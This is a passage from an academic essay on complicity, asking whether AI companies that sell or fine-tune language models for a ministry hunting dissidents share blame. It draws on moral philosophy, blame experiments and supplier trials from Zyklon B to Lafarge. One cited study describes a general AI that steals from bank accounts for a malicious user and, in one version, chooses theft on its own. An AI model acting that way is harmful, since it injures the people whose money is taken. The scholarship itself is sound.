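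Quinn's account has two weaknesses here. First, sorting posts does not obviously affect their authors. The surgeon acts on the fetus's body, whereas C's model produces a list that has no effect until somebody reads it. Second, Quinn thinks such choices are especially hard to justify because they presume the victim is available for one's purposes, but Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, objects that people can also do seemingly permissible things for the same offensive reasons, so Quinn's justification would condemn those acts too.

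A similar problem arises for suppliers, who can come close to the attitude Quinn objects to without tailoring anything. B charges by use, and its directors may be counting on a ministry with many dissidents to run up a large bill. They would then be treating the dissidents as a source of revenue. McMahan also criticizes Quinn's version, so it is far from settled.

### Tailoring as a larger contribution

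One claim in the causal view is that a custom part is harder to replace. This is often true, and it matters on Lepora and Goodin's account, but a standard model that only one company sells may be harder to replace than any amount of fine-tuning.

The second claim is that a custom part has no innocent use. This does not show that its supplier contributes more to the hunt, because a product's other uses do not reduce the harm it does. Suppose the ministry uses C's model only for the hunt, while the hunt makes up 2 per cent of its use of B's model and letters and budgets make up the rest. If B's contract is very large and C's is small, that 2 per cent may still involve more searching than all of the ministry's use of C's model.

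Innocent uses do affect what is lost when a supplier refuses to sell. If B withdraws, the ministry also loses help with letters and budgets, and some of that work may benefit the public, whereas C's withdrawal would hinder only the hunt. The lack of an innocent use matters mainly because it leaves C with no benefit to set against the harm. This bears on whether the sale is justified, and it could be true even of a product that contributes very little to that harm.

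### Five variations on the case

C knows about the hunt, does the tailoring itself, is hard to replace, and makes the ministry better at finding people. Changing these facts one at a time shows where the three views disagree.

| Case | Evidence view | Intention view | Causal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tailor that the client deceives | Not complicit | Not complicit | Contributes as much as C |
| A knowing seller of standard goods | As complicit as C | Not complicit | Depends on how replaceable the product is |
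| A tailor whose work would take the client an afternoon | As complicit as C | As complicit as C | Barely complicit |
| A client that does its own tailoring | Supplier complicit if it knew | Supplier not complicit | Supplier complicit if its base product is hard to replace |
| A supplier that adds logs or limits | Complicit if it knew | Not complicit through that work | Less complicit if they reduce the harm |

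In the first case, the ministry tells C's engineers that the system will track an infectious disease. They build a tool that links people who have met, and officers use it to trace everyone who has been in a room with a known dissident. Even if the tool is impossible to replace, engineers who had no reason to doubt the story are as hard to blame as the ones who thought they were building a spam filter.

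A defender of the causal view can reply that it measures only how much a supplier contributed, and that blame also requires knowledge. *Digital complicity* (2018) takes this approach, calling a researcher with no reason to know of an algorithm's harmful uses complicit but not blameworthy. The reply works, but it gives up the claim that a custom contribution is enough for guilt. The engineers' innocence may also be temporary. If the ministry later asks them to add a field for political party, the disease story stops being credible, and any further maintenance is knowing help.

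The problem for the intention view is B, the knowing seller, because the view clears a company that has read the ministry's plans and sells to it anyway. The best reply is to make a smaller claim. Perhaps B is complicit because it knows the plans, and C is complicit both because it knows them and because it has adopted the ministry's goal. *Digital complicity* makes a similar distinction. It treats a researcher who improves a face recognition algorithm only as a contributor, but it treats consultants who install a tracking database as co-principals as well. It reasons that people who co-operate in a wrong each take the plan as their own. That may be true of the consultants, but customizing and installing a database does not prove that they did so.

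The evidence view implies that C is no worse than B when both know the same things, but many people will feel that C is worse. Its defenders can reply that we rarely manage to imagine the two knowing the same things. B's director has read one memo, while C's engineers have spent six weeks reading what dissidents write to each other and know some of them by name, so their knowledge is more detailed and harder to ignore. If B's staff had spent six weeks reading the same messages and then sold the standard product, the difference might seem much smaller.

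In the third variation, the client could have done the work itself in an afternoon. Suppose the hunt identifies 30 people a day. If C had refused, the ministry's programmers would have fine-tuned the model themselves and started one day later. Over a year the system finds about 11,000 people, but C's help adds only the 30 found on the extra day. On the causal view, if we measure contributions by the difference they make, C is hardly complicit. But it seems wrong that a company could clear itself by choosing only easy jobs.

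The natural reply is to count what C actually did and ignore what would have happened otherwise. Gardner replies this way to the arms dealer who says that someone else would have made the sale. By that measure, C contributed to all 11,000 identifications, but so did B, whose model the ministry would have been using in the same way. Whether a supplier is hard to replace no longer matters, so the causal view explains little about tailoring in particular.

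In the fourth case, the ministry buys B's standard product and does the fine-tuning itself. The victims' situation is the same, but on the intention view the supplier is no longer complicit. Companies could therefore avoid complicity by selling the tools and leaving the last step to the client. A defender of the view can answer that a company that arranges the work this way to avoid blame has still planned the ministry's search. That seems right if the company writes the ministry a manual for the last step, but it is less convincing if the company only knows that its clients fine-tune models and never asks what for.

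The last supplier tailors its product to reduce harm. It gives the ministry a version that records which officer searched for whom and blocks searches by religion. A simple rule against tailoring would forbid this because it is customization for one client. The evidence view also has an awkward consequence here, because adding the safeguards shows that the supplier foresaw abuse. A careful company therefore creates evidence against itself that a careless one avoids. Defenders of this view can reply that foreseeing a risk is different from knowing that the harm will happen, and that a company that took precautions can better defend itself when held to account.

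On the intention view, the safeguards do not count against the supplier, because it designed them to hinder the abuse. But it still sold the rest of the system, and this view gives no reason to object to that sale if the rest is standard. On the causal view, the answer depends on whether the safeguards work. A log restrains officers only if somebody outside the ministry reads it. A manager inside the ministry could use the same log to find officers who search too little.

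### Neutral assistance in German law

German criminal lawyers have argued for decades about suppliers like B. The German Criminal Code punishes anyone who intentionally helps another person commit an intentional crime. Read literally, this covers a shopkeeper who sells a screwdriver to a man he knows is planning a burglary. Some scholars accept that result. Others have proposed limits to protect ordinary business, and tailoring plays a different part in each.

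Claus Roxin argues that knowingly helping someone who plans a crime is criminal if the help is valuable to that person only because of the crime. Selling a screwdriver to someone the seller knows wants it only for a burglary meets this condition. Supplying raw materials to a factory does not, even if the supplier knows that the factory breaks environmental law when it processes them, because the factory also uses them to make lawful goods. A helper who merely thinks a crime is possible may normally trust the customer, unless there are clear signs that the customer is inclined to commit one.

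If hunting dissidents is a crime, C's fine-tuned model has only a criminal sense. But the same can be true of a standard product. If the ministry opens a separate account with B solely for the unit that hunts dissidents, and B knows this, B is in the position of the shopkeeper with the screwdriver.

Günther Jakobs starts from social roles. He argues that a baker who sells a bread roll is not responsible if the customer uses it to poison someone, even if the baker knows of the plan, because selling bread means the same thing whoever buys it. In another of his examples, a biology student working as a waiter recognizes a poisonous ingredient in a salad and serves it anyway. Jakobs does not hold him liable for the killing, because nobody expects a waiter to know botany. Anscombe, who thought that a man could commit murder by doing his usual job at a pump, would surely have disagreed.

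Jakobs withdraws this protection from helpers who shape their conduct to fit the crime, so C would lose it and B would keep it. He also treats dangerous goods such as weapons differently, because their sellers have duties to control who gets them. B's protection therefore depends on what we think an AI company's role is. If that role includes checking what government clients want a model for, B has failed to fulfill it.

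Wolfgang Frisch gives adaptation the most weight. He asks whether the particular form of the helper's conduct makes sense only as a contribution to the offence. Selling a screwdriver in the usual way makes sense apart from any burglary, even if the shopkeeper knows one is planned, but grinding a key to fit the victim's lock does not. This test is close to the popular view of tailoring and has the same weakness, because it can clear a seller who knows exactly what is about to happen.

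The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, gives knowledge more weight. In a 2000 judgment, it considered bank staff who helped customers move money abroad anonymously and evade tax. If the principal's conduct aims exclusively at committing a crime and the helper knows this, the court no longer treats the help as an everyday act and regards the helper as having sided with the principal. A helper who only thinks a crime possible is usually not liable, unless the helper recognizes such a high risk of crime that carrying on amounts to taking up the cause of someone plainly inclined to commit it.

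Under this rule, B could be an accomplice without tailoring anything. B's liability would depend largely on how the court applied the word "exclusively." B would probably escape liability if the court considered the whole interior ministry, which also issues passports and runs fire services, but might not if it considered only the unit that searches for dissidents. Tailoring would make a prosecutor's task easier because a model that C has fine-tuned on dissidents' posts shows which of the ministry's activities C was helping.

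### Which cases divide the views

The deceived tailor is not complicit on either the evidence view or the intention view, so its case does not help us choose between them. The views differ on the knowing seller, the supplier whose client does the tailoring, and the supplier that adds safeguards to an otherwise standard system. On the evidence view, a supplier that knows about the hunt can be complicit without having built anything for it, and this seems more plausible. It is hard to see why a company that knows its product will help the police to persecute people should be innocent because it sells the same product to schools. Foot's merchant and Anscombe's man at the pump both suggest that it is not.

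These cases do not refute the smaller claim about intention. C may have adopted the ministry's goal in a way that B has not, and this may rule out defences that B could still use. But C's model also has no innocent use, which would weaken C's defence whatever C intended. To separate the effect of intention from the effect of having no innocent use, we need cases in which only one of them is present.

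Suppose that C fine-tunes its model to find dissidents for the police, and the ambulance service then discovers that the model is also very good at spotting posts by people who are about to harm themselves, and uses it to save lives. If C's defence was weak only because there was no benefit to weigh against the harm, it is now much stronger. But it seems more plausible that the discovery changes little about what C did, because C set out to find dissidents, though it may be a reason to keep the model running for the ambulance service. This suggests that intention matters in its own right.

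A supplier can be complicit without tailoring its product to any client. A factory that makes thousands of identical thumbscrews and sells them from a catalogue to any police force is at least as complicit in torture as a company that makes one pair to order, because the thumbscrews were designed for torture before anyone bought them. If that is right, the intention view is about designing something for a wrongful end, and customizing a product for a particular client is only one way to do that. A company that trained a model to detect dissent and offered it to every government at the same price would have tailored nothing, but it could not defend itself by saying that its product was standard.

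## Experiments on how people judge indirect harm

Supplier B's defence depends on the intuition that a harm counts less against a company when someone else carries it out. Psychologists and economists have tested this intuition and found that, on average, people judge someone less harshly for causing harm through another party, often even when they learn that this person foresaw the harm.

### Leniency towards indirect harm

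In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 518 Kentucky residents to read one of four versions of a story about a company that makes a cancer drug patients badly need. In every version, the price rises from $3 to $9 a pill. Participants rated how unethical the company's behaviour was.

| What the company does | Average rating (1 = not at all unethical, 10 = very) |
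|---|---|
| Raises the price itself | 7.45 |
| Sells the rights to a smaller company, which raises the price | 5.85 |
| Does the same, knowing what the buyer will charge | 6.35 |
| Pays the smaller company to sell the drug at $9 under a contract | 6.62 |

Selling the rights lowered the rating by 1.6 points. Adding that the company knew about the price rise raised it by only half a point, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the company with a contract was rated significantly lower than the one that raised the price itself.

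The contract is the closest any of these experiments comes to tailoring, because the company fits the arrangement to the harmful price. The rating with the contract was only 0.27 points higher than the rating for knowledge alone, a difference well within chance. But this is weak evidence about tailoring, because the company was giving the orders, whereas in a tailored sale the client tells the supplier what to build.

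Economists have found similar leniency when people have money at stake. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had 144 students in Zurich divide 20 points in groups of four, with each point worth about $2.40. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair split that gave the first two players 9 each and the other two 1 each. The first player could also let the second player choose. One of the other two could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the rest of the group.

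First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When they delegated the choice and the second player chose the unfair split, first players lost only 1.31 points, while second players lost 3.96. The results were similar when another group of students played ten rounds, so experience did not make people less lenient.

Some of this leniency is reasonable, since first players who delegated did not know what would happen. Only about 40 per cent of the second players who got to choose picked the unfair split. To separate the effect of taking a risk from the effect of delegating to a person, Bartling and Fischbacher also let first players delegate to a computerized die with a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair split. When the die chose that split, the first player lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing it directly. Taking a risk therefore drew less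 punishment than choosing the harm, and delegating to a person instead of a die reduced the punishment by roughly another 1.7 points.

That result suggests that people give weight to somebody else's free choice, as the companies' defence assumes. But they can be lenient even when the person in between has no choice. In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, Coffman (2011) found that outsiders punish a player less for keeping money from a poorer one if the transaction includes an intermediary, even a passive one. In Coffman's game, a player could take up to $10 that an intermediary would otherwise have had to share with the poorer player. Onlookers punished taking all of it, which left the intermediary with nothing to give, less than keeping $10 directly. If people would be just as lenient towards a supplier whose client had no choice, their leniency is poor evidence that the client's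 choice is what excuses the supplier.

People also distinguish direct from indirect harm when no second person is involved. In a 2002 study by the psychologists Royzman and Baron, an official wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver. He can lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. Across eight such cases, 54 people tended to judge the direct method worse, with an average effect of 0.70 standard deviations. Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated two of the cases with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans. They found the same preference, but among the Americans the effect was only 0.24 standard deviations in the liver case and 0.36 in the other. The preference seems to be real, but the American averages for the liver case imply that about 55 per cent of people thought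 the two methods equally wrong, 30 per cent thought the direct one worse and 15 per cent thought the indirect one worse.

### Knowledge, desire and outcome

B knows about the hunt for dissidents but does not want anyone caught. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) tested how much such beliefs and desires each matter. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether Jenny believes the heat will burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether it does. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong her behaviour was, how much blame she deserved, or how much punishment she deserved. Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in the ratings each factor explained.

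| Judgment | Belief | Desire | Whether the harm happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

*Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) still relies on these experiments for the claim that people judge wrongness mainly by what someone believed and wanted. Belief mattered more than desire for all three judgments, which counts against B and suggests that ordinary opinion is closer to the law's knowledge standard than to its purpose standard. However, Jenny does the welding herself, and people might give her beliefs less weight if she had only sold someone the torch.

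In another of Cushman's experiments, somebody always got hurt, but not always because of Jenny. In one version, she tries to burn her partner, who lets go of the metal in time but is then burned by picking up a different hot piece. People blamed her less in cases like this than when nobody got hurt, although she had done the same thing. Similarly, if the ministry never used C's model but caught dissidents with a rival's, people might blame C less than if the ministry had caught nobody. Kutz and Gardner disagree about whether unused help makes a supplier complicit, but neither gives any reason to blame C less because a rival's model succeeded.

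### Blame for the makers of general AI

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read about a multipurpose AI with millions of users. A malicious user tells it to steal from bank accounts, and it does. The developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. When 81 participants rated blame from 0 to 100, the user averaged 87.5, the developer 77.8 and the AI 49.2.

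The user's free choice and the product's generality did little to protect this developer from blame. The developer knew only that somebody might misuse the AI, which is less than B knew. But the developer in the story was also reckless, and no version had a careful developer for comparison, so we cannot tell how much of the blame was for the recklessness.

Another 78 people read a version in which the developer had not tested the AI properly. They gave the developer 82.2 for blame, which is not significantly different from the score when the developer knew of the danger and carried on. People apparently assign about as much blame for failing to look for a danger as for ignoring a known one. The comparison is imperfect because the user in this version asks only for quick money and the AI decides to steal. Still, it suggests that A's ignorance would do little to reduce the blame if A had avoided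 finding out what the ministry was doing.

Blaming the developer did not make people blame the malicious user less. In an earlier experiment with the same user and no mention of a developer, the user's average was also about 87. This result bears on Paharia and colleagues' suspicion that people are lenient about indirect harm partly because they think of blame as a fixed quantity to divide up. Some experiments require participants to divide blame this way. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, had 199 American mock jurors divide 100 per cent of the fault for accidental harms among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Of these jurors, 36 per cent gave some fault to the AI. After learning that an AI cannot bear legal fault, they moved its share to the victim or the user rather than to the company in 27 to 73 per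 cent of cases, depending on the method of calculation. If participants had to divide blame between a ministry and its supplier in this way, the supplier might look nearly innocent just because the ministry had behaved so badly.

### An experiment that would test tailoring

None of these experiments varied whether a supplier customized its product. An experiment that did would need four versions of the story about the ministry's hunt for dissidents.

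| | Standard product | Tailored product |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier does not know** | Sells ordinary access and has no reason to suspect a hunt | Fine-tunes the model on coded examples, which the ministry convincingly describes as spam |
| **Supplier knows** | Sells ordinary access, having read the ministry's plans | Fine-tunes the model on posts by dissidents, having read the same plans |

Each participant would read one version and rate the blame of the supplier and the ministry separately, from 0 to 100. To isolate the effect of tailoring, every version should give the same number of people found by the model and state that a rival could have supplied an equivalent the next day.

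The stories should also say that the ministry has already decided on its hunt. Otherwise, people might blame a supplier more for customizing its model only because customization makes the hunt more likely. Bartling and Fischbacher measured responsibility by how much each player's action raised the probability of the unfair result, and this predicted punishment better than measures based on outcomes or intentions. Suppose readers think there is a 50 per cent chance of a hunt before the sale. Ordinary access to a model raises it to 60 per cent, and it reaches 100 when the ministry decides to go ahead. The supplier is then responsible for 10 of the 50 points, or a fifth. A model built to find dissidents might raise the chance to 90 per cent, because a ministry that has ordered one will probably use it, and the supplier's share would be four-fifths.

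With these facts held constant, the experiment could help show whether tailoring matters as evidence of knowledge, as a sign of intention or as a larger contribution. If it matters only as evidence, the two knowing suppliers should get equal blame, say 70 each. If intention matters in its own right, the knowing supplier of the standard product might get 50 and the knowing tailor 70, while the two unaware suppliers both stay near 10. If tailoring matters as a larger contribution, the two knowing suppliers should again get equal blame, because their contributions are equal in the stories. To distinguish this explanation from the first, researchers could add versions in which nobody else could supply the model. Blame should then rise if contribution matters, but not if tailoring is only evidence.

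It would also help to add two versions that don't say what the supplier knew. If tailoring matters because readers infer knowledge from it, it should increase blame in these versions but not in the ones that state what the supplier knew.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. The intention view predicts that tailoring adds more blame when the supplier knows than when it does not. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between those two effects, the experiment would need about 4 × (2.8 × *s* / *d*)² participants per version, where *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings. Carro and Lagnado's ratings of the developer who ignored its test results had a standard deviation of about 29. With that spread, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 270 people per version, or nearly 1,100 for the basic four.

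### Whether the leniency is a mistake

Even a clear result would only show what people think about tailoring, and people may be reliably lenient about indirect harm and still be wrong. In another experiment by Paharia and colleagues, one story described a company that raised a drug's price to $9, and the other described a company that sold the drug to a buyer that raised the price to $15. People who read only one story rated the direct rise more unethical, at 6.85 against 5.05 for the sale, but people who compared the two stories thought the sale was worse. These rankings contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong.

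The researchers also had 43 people rate all four of the original versions, in which the price always rises to $9. The direct rise got 5.92, the sale with knowledge 5.77 and the contract 5.76. Only the sale that did not mention knowledge got a significantly lower rating, 4.56. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but it suggests that on reflection people care about distance mainly because a more distant company may have known less. This supports the evidence view.

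Paharia and colleagues conclude that the leniency is a bias. They also found that people rated a knowing sale more harshly (5.42 instead of 4.40) if they first considered that the company might have sold the drug to avoid bad publicity. People reading about indirect harm may not ask why the company arranged things that way.

Comparing cases side by side can also mislead people by making them overemphasize whatever is easy to compare, as Paharia and colleagues acknowledge. Someone rating four nearly identical stories may also want to look consistent. A philosopher who thinks another person's free choice reduces blame could therefore say people's first reaction was the better one.

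People may be lenient about indirect harm out of a habit that usually works, which could also explain why the leniency disappears on reflection. People further from a harm usually know less about it, so it normally makes sense to blame them less, and we may still do so even when a story says that they knew. Habit could cause the opposite mistake about tailoring. Suppliers that customize their products usually know more about the client's plans, so people might blame C more than B even after reading that both knew the same. Researchers could check for this by having another group compare all four suppliers. If that group didn't blame C more than B, the extra blame probably came from habit. If it did, that would be better evidence that people think tailoring matters in itself, though they could still be mistaken.

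People can also learn to take advantage of this leniency. Only 17 per cent of Bartling and Fischbacher's first players delegated the choice when nobody could punish them, compared with 56 per cent when punishment was possible. Among those who played ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five to 66 per cent in the last five. A supplier that expects the same leniency from the public has a reason to sell a standard model and let the ministry fine-tune it.

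## Criminal trials of suppliers

Criminal courts have often judged indirect harm more harshly than the participants in these experiments did. In March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg sentenced two men to death for supplying an ordinary commercial pesticide to the SS, the Nazi organization that ran the concentration camps.

### A standard pesticide

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that sold Zyklon B, a preparation of prussic acid for killing lice and other vermin. The court tried him, his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and his senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn, on a charge of supplying the gas knowing that the SS would use it to kill prisoners. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947), the firm did not handle the gas it sold, which went straight from the manufacturer to the customer.

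Tesch denied knowing about the killings. His lawyer argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses was no war crime, even if Tesch knew something about the killings, which is essentially supplier B's defence. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, did not take up this argument. He told the officers on the court that they had to be sure of three facts: that Zyklon B had killed Allied nationals, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it was being used to kill people. The product's legitimate uses mattered only as a reason to doubt that the accused knew this.

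The trial heard some evidence of tailoring. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read Tesch's report of a meeting with army leaders who wanted to kill Jews with prussic acid. By his account, Tesch had proposed releasing the gas in an enclosed space, as was done to kill vermin, and had promised to train SS men in the method. Such training would resemble the lessons D gives the ministry's officers. But the charge covered only the supply of gas, so the offer of training mattered as evidence of what Tesch knew.

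The prosecution had no such evidence against Weinbacher. It argued that he must have known because he ran the firm while Tesch travelled, up to 200 days a year. The judge advocate added that Weinbacher earned a commission on profits and asked whether he would have watched the sales figures. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and the British hanged them. The court acquitted Drosihn, who had no control over sales. The judge advocate had said that knowledge alone could not make Drosihn guilty unless he could influence or prevent the deliveries.

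American judges at Nuremberg demanded better proof that suppliers knew how their product was being used. In *Krauch*, the trial of directors of the chemical company I.G. Farben, three defendants sat on the board of Degesch, which sold Zyklon B. The tribunal accepted that the SS had used Degesch's gas for mass murder, but acquitted the directors on this charge because the evidence did not show that they knew about it. It reasoned that large shipments to the camps proved little, because crowded and unsanitary camps obviously needed insecticide.

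Weinbacher's lawyer had argued in Hamburg that killing people took much less gas than killing insects, so the murders would not have stood out in the sales figures. The seller of a general product can miss a crime for this reason. If the hunt accounts for little of the ministry's use of B's model, B may see nothing unusual in its records, whereas C's engineers work with the ministry's labels every day.

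### The same pesticide without its warning agent

Zyklon B normally contained an irritant that warned people of a leak. Gerhard Peters, who managed Degesch, arranged for the SS to receive some without it. He testified at Nuremberg that an SS officer, Kurt Gerstein, swore him to secrecy in the summer of 1943 and told him about the extermination programme. Gerstein wanted the gas without the irritant. Removing it did not make the gas more lethal, but it left fumigators and victims without a warning.

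Tesch's position resembles B's, and Peters's is closer to C's. If customization were decisive, Peters should have fared worse. German prosecutors charged him as an accessory to the murder of 300,000 people. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report *German Juror Faints When Mass Poisoning of Jews Is Described*, they counted only the deaths from gas he had supplied after Gerstein told him its purpose. The charge therefore depended on when he learned of the killings.

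Courts convicted Peters several times. According to JTA's *German Chemist Sentenced for Supplying Gas to Nazi Gas Chambers*, his sentences ranged from four and a half to six years, and he admitted that Gerstein had told him about the killing. But a Frankfurt court acquitted him in May 1955. JTA's *Prosecutor Asks Acquittal of Nazi Who Supplied Gas to Kill Jews* reports that the prosecutor had requested the acquittal because he lacked "unassailable proof" that the SS had used Peters's shipments to kill anyone. Gerstein, who was known to have had qualms about his work, might have destroyed the gas or used it as a disinfectant.

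German law by then did not punish an attempt to help that had no effect on a crime. Gardner's account would lead to the same result, but Kutz's could treat Peters as complicit even if Gerstein destroyed every tin. Tesch's lawyer had also questioned whether Tesch's gas had killed people at Auschwitz, since other firms could have supplied the camp. The prosecutor replied that Tesch's firm had a monopoly in the area. The two trials therefore differed over proof that the supplier's gas had contributed to the killings, and the missing irritant does not explain why Tesch was executed and Peters was acquitted.

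A seller could also have had an innocent reason for leaving the irritant out of Zyklon B, which weakens the omission as evidence of knowledge. The historian Jean-Claude Pressac writes, in a text on the website PHDN, that the factory in Dessau had been delivering Zyklon B without irritant since August 1942 because the usual warning agent was in short supply. The conversation with Gerstein was much better evidence against Peters.

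### Ovens for the camps

Topf and Sons, an engineering company in Erfurt, built equipment specifically for the camps. Its engineer Kurt Prüfer designed ovens that could burn far more bodies than those in a civilian crematorium, and his colleague Karl Schultze worked on ventilation for the gas chambers at Birkenau, part of the Auschwitz complex. Another engineer, Fritz Sander, tried in 1942 to patent a furnace for burning corpses continuously.

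Soviet forces arrested these three and the production manager, Gustav Braun, in 1946. Sander died in custody, and in 1948 the Soviet authorities sentenced the others to 25 years in labour camps. Prüfer told his interrogators that he had known since 1943 that the SS was murdering innocent people in the gas chambers. A confession in Soviet custody is poor evidence, and the proceedings are of little use for understanding the law of complicity. But his work suggests that he knew. In early 1943, the SS asked Topf for devices to detect traces of prussic acid in a crematorium, a request that is hard to explain innocently, and Prüfer looked for a supplier.

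Topf's ovens were much more closely tailored to the camps than Tesch's gas was, but they contributed less directly to the killing because they burned people who were already dead. The ovens let the SS keep killing on that scale without bodies piling up. How closely a supplier tailors its product to a crime is therefore a poor guide to how directly the product causes harm.

### Donations and loans

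Money is even more general-purpose than pesticide. The industrialist Friedrich Flick and his associate Otto Steinbrinck belonged to a circle of businessmen who gave money to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. Each was responsible for about 100,000 Reichsmarks a year. In 1947 the Nuremberg Military Tribunal convicted both for giving Himmler what it called "a blank check". The judges had no doubt that some of the money helped to maintain the SS, and thought it immaterial whether Himmler spent it on salaries or lethal gas.

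The judges accepted that neither man approved of the SS's atrocities. They treated this, and the men's fear of reprisals, as reasons for leniency. Flick's seven-year sentence also covered slave labour and plunder, so it is hard to tell how seriously the judges took the donations.

In 1949, another Nuremberg tribunal acquitted Karl Rasche, a director of Dresdner Bank, over the bank's loans to SS businesses that used forced labour, though he went to prison on other charges. The tribunal compared a bank to a merchant selling any other commodity. It held that such a loan might be immoral but "can hardly be said to be a crime", even if the banker knew how the borrower would use the money.

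Rasche had also arranged for the bank to give Himmler's circle about 50,000 marks a year, according to the prosecution's 1948 opening statement. The judges acquitted him over these payments because they found no proof that he knew Himmler was using the money for crimes. This is consistent with *Flick* if the two tribunals disagreed only about what the donors knew.

The ruling on the loans is much harder to reconcile with the conviction of Tesch, who was also a merchant selling a commodity. Perhaps a loan contributes less directly than a poison, but the judges in *Flick* considered it irrelevant what the money bought. Rasche's acquittal remains one of the best precedents for a company that claims to have provided only neutral assistance, and judges in American suits against companies have disagreed about what it means.

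### Help "specifically directed" at a crime

The international courts of the 1990s and 2000s tried people who had supplied whole armies. In 1999, appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described an accomplice's acts as "specifically directed" to assist a particular crime. The phrase had little effect on verdicts until the appeal of Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of staff of the Yugoslav army.

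Perišić had sent weapons, ammunition, fuel and officers to the Bosnian Serb army, which shelled civilians in Sarajevo and murdered thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica. The trial judges sentenced him to 27 years in prison. In February 2013, the appeal judges acquitted him, reasoning as follows:

1. The act element of aiding and abetting requires specific direction, which is a link between the help and the crimes themselves, not just between the help and the recipient's activities in general.
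2. When the helper is close to the crime, the link may be obvious. When the helper is far away, the court has to look for it explicitly.
3. The Bosnian Serb army was fighting a war as well as committing crimes, and the supplies were of a kind and quantity that it could have used for lawful fighting.
4. Perišić's knowledge of the crimes could not establish the link by itself, and there was not enough other evidence for it.

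This is the closest that criminal law has come to a test of tailoring. Liability depends on what the help was aimed at, so a helper who knew about the crimes can be cleared because the help also had lawful uses. B could use this defence because it sells a general model to a ministry that also writes letters and issues passports, but C could not because it built its model for the hunt.

Help can be specifically directed at a crime without being tailored to it. If a general sends standard ammunition to a firing squad that has run out, he directs his help at the killing without altering the ammunition. Two of the judges who acquitted Perišić also thought that specific direction might belong more logically with the mental element, which would bring it closer to the intention view.

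Other judges soon rejected the requirement. In September 2013, the appeal judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone upheld a 50-year sentence for former Liberian president Charles Taylor, who had given Sierra Leonean rebels weapons, ammunition and other support. They held that even innocuous items can assist a crime, and that the test is the actual effect of the help. The remark about satellite phones that the Ninth Circuit quoted against Cisco comes from this judgment.

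Taylor's help had a substantial effect on the crimes because terrorizing civilians was central to how the rebels fought. He helped them commit atrocities by keeping their operations going, even if they fired some of the bullets at soldiers. By the same reasoning, B's help with letters and budgets would not excuse it if its model also had a substantial effect on the hunt.

In January 2014, a different panel at the Yugoslav tribunal rejected the *Perišić* requirement in *Šainović*, a case about the expulsion of Albanians from Kosovo. After reviewing earlier judgments and national laws, most of the panel concluded that customary international law did not require specific direction. The following year the tribunal ordered a retrial of two Serbian security officials, partly because the judges who acquitted them had applied that requirement. The tribunal refused to reopen Perišić's case, so he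 stayed free.

Defenders of specific direction worry that without it, any government that arms an ally could become an accomplice when the ally commits crimes. A cloud company with a hundred government customers might share this worry. The requirements of knowledge and substantial effect already protect many of these suppliers, though perhaps not all. Specific direction would also let a client protect its suppliers by mixing its crimes with lawful work. If the ministry used the same model for the hunt and its passport office, B might escape liability however much it knew.

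### Chemicals for Iraq

Dutch courts convicted a supplier of a dual-use chemical without asking whether he had adapted it. In the 1980s, the trader Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, which is used to dye textiles and to make mustard gas. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranians and its own Kurdish population.

In 2005, a court in The Hague sentenced van Anraat to 15 years for complicity in war crimes. An appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years, and in 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court reduced it by six months because the proceedings had lasted too long. Under Dutch law, someone who knowingly accepts a considerable chance of a result can count as intending it, so van Anraat could be convicted without having wanted the attacks. This test is less demanding than the knowledge standard.

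The trial court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew Iraq's leaders intended to destroy the Kurds as a group. A supplier's knowledge therefore affects which crimes it is complicit in, as well as whether it is complicit at all.

### Lafarge and the knowledge standard

The French cement company Lafarge kept a plant running in northern Syria during the civil war by paying armed groups, including Islamic State. Appeal judges in Paris dismissed a charge of complicity in crimes against humanity because the company had wanted only to keep the plant open. The Court of Cassation's *Decision* (2021) reversed that ruling. The court held that, under French law, an accomplice need only know that others are committing or will commit crimes against humanity and that its help makes those crimes easier to commit, even if it does not approve of them. Lafarge's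 wish to stay in business was a motive and did not show that it lacked the necessary intent.

This clearly rejects the purpose standard, and it could also matter in French investigations of spyware companies. But the court applied its rule to payments of several million dollars to an organization "whose purpose is purely criminal", and B could point out that an interior ministry has many lawful functions. B could not rely on that defence, however, because the court's general rule does not require the recipient to be purely criminal.

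The 2021 decision allowed the complicity charge to proceed without deciding whether Lafarge was guilty. On 13 April 2026, a Paris court convicted the company and several former executives of a different offence, financing terrorism. According to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), the judges found that Lafarge had paid three armed groups nearly 5.6 million euros. They rejected its claim that it was a victim of extortion because the company could have closed the plant. The former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, was sentenced to six years in prison.

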